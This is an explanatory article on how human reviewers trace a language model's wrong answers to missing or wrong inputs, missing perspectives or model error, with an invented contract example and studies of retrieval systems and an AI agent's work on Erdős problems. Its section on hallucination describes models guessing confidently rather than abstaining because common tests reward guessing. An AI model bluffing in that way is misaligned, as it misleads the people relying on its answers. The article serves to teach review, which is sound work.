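# How experts review language model answers for missing inputs and missing perspectives

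## What does it mean to review a language model's answer?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers fit a very large statistical model to a body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to read contracts, summarise medical notes, write software and advise on business decisions. Reviewing an answer means checking it, before or after someone uses it, with the power to change or reject it. The person who does this is the *reviewer*.

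Reviewing a language model's answer is harder than proofreading because the answer often doesn't show why it is wrong. The model may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well from an outdated file or a set of documents missing a crucial page. It may also have answered the exact question asked but left out something that a person from the relevant profession would have raised first.

### What the model receives

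A model can draw only on what it learned in training and on its *input*, the material that software passes to it when it answers. Engineers also call this material context. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines context in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as the full set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into the model when it generates text.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages from different sources. OpenAI writes some of them, and the company that built the application writes others, usually standing instructions. The list also includes the user's request, results from programs such as a web search, and the model's own earlier replies. The model receives a document only if it arrives through one of these channels.

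The person asking usually sees only part of what the model is given. OpenAI notes that users may not know the standing instructions exist. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software cuts it, and the user may not know which parts the model can still read. Someone who pasted in a contract on Monday may wrongly assume on Thursday that the model can still read it. Some applications summarise a long conversation instead of cutting it, but Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

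The request a user types can be a small part of the model's input. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists the other inputs in Claude Code, its programming tool: standing instructions, project files, saved memories and short guides to particular tasks. Company staff who read transcripts of their own use found single requests with conflicting instructions, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another to add no comments.

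The opposite fault, leaving out context the model needs, is probably more common in office work. Anthropic cautions developers against instructions that falsely assume shared context, and ordinary users can make the same mistake. Someone who has known for two years that a contract changed may not think to mention it. Pasting in everything does not reliably fix this. Models recall information less accurately as the input grows, so a document can be in the input and still have little effect on the answer.

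### Why an answer arrives anyway

A clerk who had no file would ask for the file. A language model will often just answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this to both stages of training. (A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model produces with confidence.)

In the first stage the model learns the patterns of a large body of text. The argument compares two tasks: generating a valid statement, and sorting statements into valid and invalid. Generating is at least as hard, since it implicitly requires sorting every candidate. From this the paper derives a lower bound on errors:

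err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of statements it would sort wrongly, given an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and the researchers argue that it is small after this stage. Spelling follows patterns, so sorting is easy and errors are rare, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

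Later training could teach the model to abstain when unsure, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know". If p is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never scores worse on average. If each mistake instead loses a point, a guess earns 2p − 1 on average, which beats abstaining only when p is above one half. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains the incentive the same way.

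The theory concerns facts that are rare or absent in training data. A private amendment to a private contract is an extreme case, since a model could not infer its terms from any amount of public text. Still, the bound applies to models that have just finished the first stage of training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, also rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

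In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that lacked a necessary premise. The models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of them, although they did well on complete questions. The lowest figure comes from a 14-billion-parameter open model, which is small by current standards, so it is weak evidence about the leading commercial products. In some cases, the model's intermediate reasoning identified the missing premise, but the final answer did not reflect it.

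### Three jobs called "human in the loop"

People who review answers are often called "humans in the loop", which is confusing because two other groups share the name. *A human-in-the-loop approach to collaborating with gen AI* (Jana, 2026) uses it for a person who applies subject knowledge, an understanding of the situation and professional judgement to refine a model's output. Jana, who heads AI research and standards in Google's trust and safety organisation, also uses it in the article for people who help to train models and people who help to test them.

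The third use comes from software that acts as well as writes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes a program in which the model selects an action, such as cancelling a customer's order. The program then records a request for approval and pauses. Once a person approves or rejects the action, the program resumes from the same point.

A person who reviews a language model's answer can correct a figure, get a missing document and ask again, or reject the whole answer. Someone who labels training data influences how a future model behaves, without seeing the questions people will later ask it. Someone who approves actions decides only whether to allow a particular action. In practice, approval overlaps with review when an answer is the reason for the action, because a person who sees only a request to cancel order 123 cannot tell whether the customer wanted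 that.

*Reviewer* here always means a person, and *automated grader* means a model that scores or criticises another model's answers. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, separates the two roles by authority. The grader advises, and the human owner of the manuscript accepts, rejects or overrides the advice. The owner must override it in some cases, including when the grader contradicts evidence that the owner supplied, misrepresents a cited source or approves an unsupported claim.

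### Four wrong answers about one contract

An invented example shows the difficulty a reviewer faces. A manager at a catering firm wants to end the firm's contract to run a hospital canteen and asks a language model how much notice the firm must give.

Clause 14.2 of the signed contract set a notice period of sixty days, but an amendment signed two years later raised it to ninety. Clause 14.3 allows the firm to leave on fourteen days' notice if the hospital stops paying, which it has not done. A schedule at the back lists forty of the firm's employees whose jobs depend on the contract, and in this imaginary country an employer must consult staff representatives before committing itself to dismissals on that scale. The right answer is therefore that the firm must consult the representatives first and then give ninety days' notice.

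| Cause | What the model had | Its answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The signed contract, no amendment | "You must give sixty days' written notice under clause 14.2." | Find the amendment, supply it, ask again |
| Wrong input | The signed contract and a superseded draft of the amendment | "You must give 120 days' written notice under clause 14.2, as amended." | Replace the draft with the signed version, and find out how the draft got into the folder |
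| Missing perspective | The signed contract and the signed amendment | "You must give ninety days' written notice under clause 14.2, as amended." | Bring in someone who knows labour law, and put the consultation ahead of the notice |
| Model error | The signed contract and the signed amendment | "You must give fourteen days' written notice under clause 14.3." | Correct the reading by hand, or try another model |

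The four answers have the same grammar and sound equally confident, and each cites a clause number, so precision doesn't help a reviewer choose between them. Kalai and colleagues point out that bluffs tend to be specific, as when an exam candidate writes "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be honest. The ninety-day answer might do the most damage, because a reviewer who checks the number against the amendment will find that it is right.

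A *missing input* is information that the correct answer depends on but the model was not given. A *wrong input* is information in what the model was given that is false, outdated or about something else. A *missing perspective* is a consideration, discipline or affected party that the answer should have taken into account but didn't, even if its stated facts are right. *Model error* covers the remaining cases, in which the model gives a wrong answer despite having correct and sufficient inputs.

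Choosing the wrong repair wastes effort and can hide the problem. If the amendment is missing, a better model will read clause 14.2 more carefully but still answer sixty days. If the model confused two clauses, adding documents will not help and may make the answer worse. The reviewer therefore needs a way to find the cause, such as the *re-run test*, in which the reviewer asks again with one input added or corrected and compares the result with repeat runs on the original inputs.

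An input can be missing without leaving a visible gap in the material, and the laboratory tests mostly do not cover this case. Gu and colleagues count a question as answerable when the material provided supports exactly one valid answer. The question in the first row of the table meets that definition, because the signed contract, read alone, supports only one answer, sixty days. A model that had learned to decline every incomplete question could still answer this one. A careful lawyer would ask whether anyone had amended the contract, and a model might too, but nothing in the contract shows a need to ask. Someone who remembers the amendment would spot the mistake at once.

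The causes can overlap. Without the staffing schedule, the model could not have known about the forty jobs, and the third case would have been partly one of missing input. A misunderstanding can also come from either a missing input or a model error. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and loses all the files on it. The model erred if the request was clear, but if the request was ambiguous, the model lacked information about what the user meant. Users can also supply wrong inputs in the question itself, for instance by telling the model that nobody ever changed the contract. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, though a model usually cannot check a premise about a private document.

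### Who reviews, and what they check

Jana describes a good workplace reviewer as someone who knows the situation behind the task, can vouch that the inputs are accurate, knows what people will do with the output, and can vet the logic when the problem is new. Reviewers should check more when the stakes are higher and when a decision affects more people.

This fits the contract case fairly well. Vouching for the inputs exposes the superseded draft, and vetting the logic exposes the misread clause. A reviewer who knows that the manager will post the notice tomorrow has a reason to ask what else must happen first, but needs some knowledge of labour law to find the answer. The approach works less well for the missing amendment, because every document the model received in that case was accurate. A reviewer could truthfully vouch for all of them and still pass the answer, so reviewers need to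 check separately whether any documents are missing.

Jana adds that the reviewer can often be the person who produced the output with the model. This takes little effort and is surely enough for a routine email, but a manager who forgot the amendment when asking the question is likely to forget it again when reading the reply. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, makes the manager even less likely to notice the omission. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026), an evaluation of literature reviews that models wrote, also cautions that non-expert users may not know enough about a field to judge such text critically.

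Software teams have the most settled routine, because programmers were reviewing each other's changes long before language models existed. Google Cloud has described one team's practice, in which each proposed change comes with a machine-written note on what it alters, what it might break and how risky it is. The note saves reading time, but it also directs the reviewer's attention, and it will omit any fact about the system that the model writing it lacked.

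Experts who score models for research do a narrower job. For *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision questions, they rated anonymous answers from one to five on five attributes, including whether the information suited the domain and whether the plan was concrete and realistic. Judging six answers to one question took about five hours. The questions were self-contained and the models received nothing else, so the experts had no supporting documents whose reliability they needed to check. High marks in such a test are evidence about a model's judgement on complete questions, but they do not show how well it would do if a manager gave it incomplete or misremembered information.

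"A human checked it" can describe many kinds of review, so some researchers now report the details. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes a checklist where researchers state who examined the model's outputs, what expertise those people had, how independent they were, and whether they read everything or a sample. For the catering firm, the checklist would show one reviewer, who had no legal training and was the same person who asked the question.

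## How can a reviewer tell whether the inputs or the model caused an error?

A wrong answer is poor evidence about its own cause. "Sixty days" is what a model would write about the canteen contract if nobody had given it the amendment, and it is also what a model would write if it had the amendment and skipped it. A reviewer can separate the two with a short investigation:

1. Recover exactly what the model received.
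2. Ask whether a competent person could answer from that material alone.
3. Check the material against its sources.
4. If the software worked in several steps, find the first step whose output is wrong given its input.
5. Add or correct one input and run the question again.
6. Compare the result with repeat runs on the unchanged inputs.

The first four steps identify a suspected cause, and the last two test it. Few mistakes justify all six. A reviewer can correct a misspelt client name and move on, but a wrong notice period that may recur in thirty other contracts is worth an afternoon's investigation.

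### Recovering what the model received

Software teams call the full record of an exchange a trace. *AI Evals*, hamel.dev's guide for people building products on language models, defines it as every action, message, tool call and data retrieval from the user's first query to the final response. A reviewer can search the input in the trace for the amendment. If there is no trace, the reviewer has to infer the input from the files in a folder, which can be badly misleading.

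Many business systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead of passing whole folders to the model. The software splits the documents into passages, searches for those closest to the question, and puts a handful of them into the input. The search can miss the passage that matters, and even when it succeeds, the software may drop text afterwards to save space. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 7,739 cases in which the search had returned every necessary passage. In 27% of them, the software lost the answer while fitting the passages into a limited space. A reviewer who checked only the search results would have assumed that the model had the answer in every case.

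People who use an ordinary chat product usually have no trace, but they can still control the input by opening a new conversation with only the relevant documents and one plain question. hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025) gives the example of a shopping bot that states the wrong return policy on the fourth turn. In a new conversation, the tester asks only for that product's return window. If the answer is still wrong, the earlier conversation didn't cause the error, which probably came from the search or the system's basic knowledge. If the answer is right, something in the earlier turns mattered, and the tester can replay the real conversation up to the turn before the mistake to see how the bot responds next.

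### Could anyone have answered from this?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard treatment of the second step. It examines whether RAG systems fail because the model misuses what the search found or because the search didn't find enough. It defines a context C, the set of facts supplied with a question Q, as sufficient if and only if there is some answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. This means the context must contain everything needed for a definitive answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory material is insufficient.

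In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context is "Ali lives in Paris". This context is insufficient to answer the question because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the fact that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

Reviewers can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so it works on live questions. However, a context can be sufficient and still be false. The canteen contract without its amendment counts as sufficient, just as it met the similar definition that Gu and colleagues use. The second step therefore finds only gaps that are noticeable from the context itself.

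To apply the definition at scale, the researchers used an automated grader, which they call an autorater. They first labelled 115 deliberately difficult cases by hand. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the hand labels 93% of the time, and 87% without the example. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text reached 81%, but that method works only when the answer is already known. The autorater's accuracy is good for sorting thousands of cases, but 93% means about eight mistakes in 115, so a reviewer shouldn't use it to settle an individual dispute.

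On a human-labelled set of questions, Joren and colleagues recorded how often each model answered correctly, declined to answer, or gave a wrong answer:

| Model | Context | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
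| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Insufficient context made wrong answers far more common for Gemini and Claude but made little difference for GPT-4o, mainly because GPT-4o declined to answer more often. All three models also got some questions wrong when the context was sufficient. These are 2024 models, so the exact rates are out of date, but the table is still the clearest demonstration that missing inputs and model faults both cause errors in the same system.

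Supplying documents also made the models decline less often. In one comparison, Gemini declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had some. Claude's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's barely changed. The researchers suspect that any context, useful or not, raises a model's confidence.

On larger public test sets, when the autorater judged the context insufficient, the models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some of these were lucky guesses, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has even odds of being right. Often the model filled the gap with knowledge from training. So a reviewer can't conclude from a right answer that the inputs were adequate. A system may regularly be missing documents and still answer correctly when general knowledge is enough.

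Later researchers have mostly tried to refine the two-way label. *CLADE* (2026) criticises it for grouping partial evidence with insufficient evidence, although a passage can narrow an answer down without settling it. The distinction is useful because partial evidence often points to the document that someone should fetch next. *S2G-RAG* (2026) goes further by having a model judge whether the context is sufficient and, if not, list the missing items. The model must judge the context "insufficient" whenever it doesn't support the answer, even if the model could supply the answer from memory.

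That rule is probably more important for human experts than for models. A lawyer who remembers the ninety-day amendment can easily assume it is in the file when it isn't, and then blame the model for ignoring it.

### Checking the material against its sources

The lawyer's memory becomes useful again in the third step, when the reviewer checks whether each document is genuine, current and about the right matter, and whether anything that should accompany it is missing. For the canteen contract, the reviewer compares the file with the signed originals and asks the hospital or the firm's own records department about amendments.

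The model can't do this check for itself from the text alone, because an altered passage looks like any other. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which the researchers had swapped the correct answer for a plausible wrong one. The models had instructions to decline when the evidence was misleading, but the instructions failed. The test used a single altered passage at a time, with no second source to contradict it, which is also the usual situation when someone leaves an outdated draft in a folder.

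Citations do little to show whether the inputs or the model caused an error. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of two commercial products, CustomGPT.ai and Google's Gemini with file search. Excluding trap questions about gaps in the documents, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini gave 70. Retrieved material accompanied 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Gemini's. Typically, the search had returned something that didn't settle the question, and the model answered anyway. A reviewer who treats a citation as proof of good inputs would have judged the inputs sound for nearly all of these wrong answers.

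### Finding the first wrong step

A system that answers from documents may rewrite the question, run a search and choose among the results before it writes an answer. A mistake in an early step can cause errors in every later one, so the standard advice is to find the earliest failure before examining the others. *improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, suggests comparing each step with what a person would have done.

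A reviewer has to judge each step by the input it received. If a model reads a contract without its amendment and writes the original term, "sixty days," the model did its step correctly and the search failed by missing the amendment. If the search used the wrong hospital name because an earlier step had garbled it, the search also worked correctly, and the reviewer has to go back another step.

In an unusually large study, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had eighteen medical experts review 800 answers to 200 questions. The answers came from GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1, each with and without retrieved documents. The experts made 80,502 judgements, separately assessing whether the retrieved passages were relevant, whether the model used the relevant ones, and whether the final answer was correct and complete.

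Only 22% of the passages the search returned were relevant, and the sixteen passages for each question together covered only a third of the statements that a correct answer had to contain. The models then made things worse, as well under half of the passages they cited were relevant. Factual accuracy was up to 6% lower with retrieval than when the same model answered from memory. A reviewer who saw only the final answers could not have told whether to fix the search or the model.

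On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, pairs of experts scored 0.93 on which passages the model had cited, 0.76 on whether a passage was relevant, and 0.51 on whether a statement was factually correct. Questions about inputs seem to be easier to settle than questions about truth, which is a reason to start with them.

Studies disagree about which cause is more common. In Kim and colleagues' study, the search missed most of what the models needed. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) split medical questions into smaller parts and found nearly the reverse. In 28.4% of the parts, the model relied on what it had learned in training instead of the evidence, while the evidence itself failed in only 7.0%. The studies used different document collections, models and definitions, so neither ratio transfers to a catering firm's contracts, and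 a team has to count its own errors to learn which cause is more common in its work.

### Changing one input and running again

By this point the reviewer suspects that a missing input, such as the amendment, caused the error. In the re-run test, the reviewer adds the amendment, changes nothing else, and asks the model again. If the answer becomes right, the amendment probably mattered.

The conclusion is only probable because the same model can give different answers to the same question, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday. If a model answers a question correctly three times in ten, a reviewer who sees a wrong answer and simply asks again has a 30% chance of getting a correct one. Because reviewers investigate only wrong answers, the answers they review will include some that were wrong by chance, and these tend to improve on a second run whatever the reviewer changes.

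In an invented example, a firm collects 100 wrong answers and finds that in 55 of them the model lacked a document it needed. Staff rerun those 55 questions twice, once with the missing document supplied and once with nothing changed.

| What changed | Questions run | Now right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document added | 55 | 44 |
| Nothing | 55 | 5 |
| Difference | | 39 |

About 39 of the 100 errors are attributable to missing documents. Documents were missing in 55 cases, but in some of these the gap made no difference or wasn't the only problem. Of the 55 answers, 44 came right once the documents were supplied, but about five of those would have come right anyway. That leaves about 39, or 71% of the cases with a gap.

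The figure of 39 is an estimate for the group, so nobody can identify which particular 39 it refers to. With only 55 questions, chance could also move the figure by about seven in either direction, so it would be fairer to tell a manager "somewhere between 32 and 46."

For one important answer, the reviewer can run the question several times with the missing input and several times without it. Suppose the model answers ninety days in none of ten runs without the amendment and in nine of ten with it. Then the inputs caused the error. If the counts are four and six, the test mainly shows that the model is unreliable on this question, and that its next answer needs checking whatever the inputs.

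The runs being compared should differ only in whether the model has the missing document. Each run needs a fresh conversation, or the earlier wrong answer becomes part of the input. The model version and the standing instructions have to stay the same. A reviewer who adds the amendment and also types "check the notice period carefully" has changed two things and can't tell which one affected the answer. The reviewer should add the document itself, in the form the system would normally supply. If the reviewer types "the notice period is now ninety days" instead, a correct answer only shows that the model can copy. It also helps if the person marking the answers doesn't know which runs had the document.

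A stricter control adds an irrelevant document of similar length, because extra text can change an answer whatever it contains. *MuninAI* (2026) tested three models both without documents and with a fixed set of search results placed before the question. The documents lowered all three models' scores, by 0.18 to 0.31. When the search had missed the relevant paper, the two Qwen models declined to answer because the figure was absent, although without documents they would have tried to answer from training. So when an answer improves or fails after a reviewer adds a file, the change may have little to do with the fact the reviewer meant to test.

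### From one error to a hundred

Reviewers don't have time to run six steps on every wrong answer, so product teams first find out which errors are common. They call this error analysis. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) gives a widely taught version. The Pragmatic Engineer describes Hamel Husain as a machine-learning engineer who has worked at Airbnb and GitHub. He and Shreya Shankar have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers.

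A domain expert reads logged cases and writes free notes about what is wrong, at first recording only the earliest failure in each. The expert then groups similar notes into failure types and counts them. Husain and Shankar recommend that the expert annotate at least thirty cases before seeing a model's suggestions, since early suggestions can bias the expert's judgement. After that, a model can search the remaining cases for likely matches, which the expert accepts or rejects. About 100 varied cases are usually enough to start. The expert stops when new cases no longer reveal new failure types or change the old ones.

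The hamel.dev guide advises against writing a scoring checklist first, because reviewers who have one can concentrate on its items and overlook everything else. Missing inputs are especially easy to overlook this way, since few people would think to put "the amendment wasn't in the folder" on a checklist for answers. The guide also tells reviewers to record problems that aren't the model's fault, such as when a support bot can't provide a tracking link because nobody connected it to the courier.

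It advises reviewers not to ask why an error happened until the team has decided which errors to fix. This postpones diagnosis but saves effort, because the expert writes "gives the old notice period" and moves on, and somebody investigates only if that note keeps recurring. But a failure type named after a symptom can hide several causes. Of twenty outdated notice periods, twelve might come from missing amendments, five from superseded drafts and three from misreadings. Each group needs a different repair, so the team should count the errors again by cause after the diagnosis.

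The work usually needs both engineers and a domain expert. According to hamel.dev's *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025), engineers notice failed searches and broken tools, while a domain expert should judge the outcome, such as whether the patient now has an appointment. In the canteen case, the lawyer knows that sixty days is wrong but may need an engineer to find out what happened to the amendment. All of this is practitioners' advice. Husain calls the guide sharp opinions about what works in most cases, and it includes no controlled comparison with other methods.

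### Letting a model sort the errors

Models can also draw up the error categories. ErrorMap, a method from Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues' *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), gives an analyst model each wrong answer along with the question, any reference answer, and correct answers from other models. The analyst model lists what a correct answer would require, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and names the first major error. Further rounds group these labels into broader types. The team derived seventeen main categories, which they call ErrorAtlas, from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 test sets. The whole process took about three hours, far less than a panel of experts would need.

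Its accuracy is harder to judge. Another model accepted about 91% of the individual diagnoses, which is encouraging, but the researchers concede that using one model to check another is circular. They also reworded the analyst's instructions and examined 100 pairs of labels by hand. Most pairs described the same problem in broader or narrower terms, but 25 named different errors. The researchers attribute this to the fact that one mistake can fit several descriptions. That is still a lot of disagreement if the label determines which department has to fix the error.

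A more basic limit is that none of the seventeen main categories covers a missing or wrong input. The largest, "Missing Required Element", accounts for about 16% of failures and refers to something absent from the answer. In one published case, GPT-4o was asked "what does tasmar contain". It named the active ingredient of this Parkinson's drug, then described how the drug works. The reference answer also listed thirteen inactive ingredients, so the analyst recorded an omitted ingredient list. That label describes the answer fairly, but the model had no package leaflet to consult, and a reviewer can't tell from the label whether it misread the question or lacked the list. The reviewer could find out by supplying the leaflet and asking again.

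Automated error classification works better when it includes the model's inputs. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) sorts errors by stage. At the writing stage, its grader receives the passages given to the model as well as the wrong and right answers, so it can distinguish a question the model should have declined to answer from one where it got a number wrong. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, trained a dedicated model to assign errors to six main and fifteen finer categories, with a score and written feedback.

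Automated maps seem best suited to comparing models, which is much of what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use theirs for. A category that is slightly too broad does more harm when a team is looking for faults in its own product. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) describes users who keep complaining about "lag". A model files the complaints under general performance issues, so the team never notices that its product is slow. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a compromise in which a person writes the notes while a program updates the list of failure types, rechecks earlier cases for each new type, and picks what to read next.

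### Matching the repair to the cause

Each cause has its own pattern of evidence, and the repair follows from it.

| Cause | Could a competent person answer correctly from the input? | What changes the answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | No, and they might not notice the gap | Adding the document | Fetch it, and find out why the system lacked it |
| Wrong input | No, the material would mislead them too | Replacing the false document | Correct the source, and recheck other answers that used it |
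| Missing perspective | They could get the stated facts right and still miss the issue | Raising the neglected issue, if the model knows the field | Consult someone from that discipline |
| Model error | Yes | A repeat run or another model, sometimes nothing | Correct the answer by hand, and change the model if the error recurs |

Fetching a document sometimes requires changing how the software searches. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a user who asks for the specifications of the server used in a certain project. The project files contain only the server's ID, and a system that searches once doesn't look up that ID in a second database. Google's newer system keeps searching until it has sufficient context. Kim and colleagues addressed the faults they had found by filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting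 the search queries. Together these changes raised Llama's results by 12% on one medical test and 8.2% on another, with smaller gains for GPT-4o.

Rewording the prompt, a quick repair that many people try first, can't supply a missing input. The new request contains no more information about the amendment than the old one did, so the answer will still be sixty days, as it would be with a better model. At most, better wording can make the model decline to answer, and only where the gap is visible. Even training a model to decline is unreliable. When Joren and colleagues retrained a small open model on examples that included "I don't know", it declined about 2% of questions on one test set, down from 11.8% before retraining.

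Some answers also become correct by chance when a reviewer rewords the prompt. In the invented example, rerunning the original prompt corrected five of the 55 answers, so a new prompt that corrected six would be little evidence that the rewording helped.

The prompt is the right place for the repair in one situation, when the missing input is a preference that nobody specified. *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (hamel.dev, 2025) notes that teams often find a model failing to meet preferences they never stated, such as short replies. A sentence in the instructions supplies the preference. Similarly, a manager can type the amendment's terms into the request, and the answer will be right because the missing fact has been supplied. But the next person who asks about the contract will get sixty days again.

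### When two causes occur together

In the invented example, 11 of the 55 answers stayed wrong after the staff supplied the missing document. Some of these probably had a second fault. The model may have relied on its training instead of the document, misread the document, or needed another one that nobody had thought of.

Testing one repair at a time can miss this. Suppose that the canteen system lacks the amendment and that its model also tends to confuse clause 14.2 with clause 14.3. The reviewer runs the question ten times under each of four conditions and counts the correct statements of the notice period:

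| | Current model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Contract only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Contract and amendment | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A reviewer who changes the model first sees no improvement and wrongly concludes that the model was fine. A reviewer who adds the amendment first sees a small improvement, but finds the second fault only by keeping the amendment in place and then changing the model. Reviewers should therefore correct the inputs first and keep each correction in place while testing the next. The error count should list both causes, because the result required both repairs and the nine correct answers can't sensibly be divided between them.

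Sometimes a reviewer can't tell whether the inputs or the model caused an error. Joren and colleagues examined wrong responses where the context was sufficient, and in a substantial number of cases they found the source of the error hard to determine. A reviewer with a notice to send tomorrow can correct the figure by hand, record the cause as unknown, and keep the trace so someone can rerun the question later.

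## What do missing and wrong inputs do to answers in real work?

One of the clearest counts of input errors comes from mathematics, where a problem is supposed to contain everything needed to solve it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on 700 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind and that a public database still listed as open. The agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, produced dozens of proofs that were correct but solved a different problem from the one Erdős meant.

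### Seven hundred open problems

The agent, Aletheia, runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think. During one week in December 2025, it attempted every problem still marked "open" in a database kept by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. The label means roughly that at least one professional searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Some of these problems are hard, and others have simply attracted little attention.

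Aletheia includes an automated grader that checks proofs written in ordinary language, and 212 of the 700 answers passed it. Mathematicians then screened the 212. Most of them weren't specialists in the relevant area, so they worked quickly and accepted some noise in their judgements to cut the pile to 27 candidates. Specialists studied those closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new. Twelve of the 212 answers remained ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended. The mathematicians marked the other 200 as follows:

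| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The 137 flawed answers were mathematically wrong, presumably mostly because of model errors, although the paper doesn't sort them by cause. The 50 answers in the middle row had sound reasoning. They make up nearly four in five of the 63 technically correct answers, and a reviewer who checked only the proofs would have accepted all of them. The mathematicians didn't mark the 488 answers that failed the automated check, so the table doesn't show how many good answers the grader rejected.

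Whether an answer counted as correct also depended a little on the grader. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it with minor corrections and one marked it wrong. They disagreed about a single deduction, which Aletheia had justified with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four graders thought the step was familiar enough to leave unproved, and the fifth thought it was too loose. They still disagreed after arguing about it, so the team published the output of a different run for that problem.

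Of the 13 answers in the bottom row, nine were to problems already solved in the literature. Aletheia found the published result for five of those problems. For the other four, it produced its own proof, and people later found an earlier one. That left four answers that seemed new, down from nine at an earlier stage of the checking. Finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem was the slowest part of the project and took more effort than checking the mathematics.

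### How a correct proof can miss the problem

The most common cause was a convention that nobody had stated to the agent. Mathematicians use some terms in more than one valid sense. For example, "convolution", a way of combining two sequences, can mean additive convolution, which pairs terms whose positions add up to a given number, or Dirichlet convolution, which pairs terms whose positions multiply to it. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team hadn't given that explanation to Aletheia, which often picked the wrong reading. The missing input was public and would have fitted on a page.

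In other cases the website had copied a problem wrongly or dropped a condition, or Erdős had made such an error in his own writing. A missing condition often makes a problem too easy, and many of the 50 answers were trivial as a result. A trivial solution to a problem that has been open for decades is a useful warning sign, but Feng and colleagues stress that this sign isn't always present.

Problem 75 had no such signal. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. The problem asks whether this number can be ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than that of the counting numbers, even though every large finite piece of the graph contains a big group of points with no lines between them. Aletheia answered yes and derived the result from a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson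 published in 2020. The argument was correct, and the problem it solved wasn't trivial. Another Google model tackled a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about.

Outside experts then pointed out that the problem on the website wasn't the one Erdős intended. The website had accurately copied a flawed statement from a 1995 paper by Erdős. He had stated the problem properly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and in another 1995 paper. For the stronger version, the researchers print the corrected wording, which requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points and to need ℵ₁ colours. Without the limit on points, a solver can use a far larger graph, where it is easier to force the use of many colours, and the proof in the researchers' paper does this.

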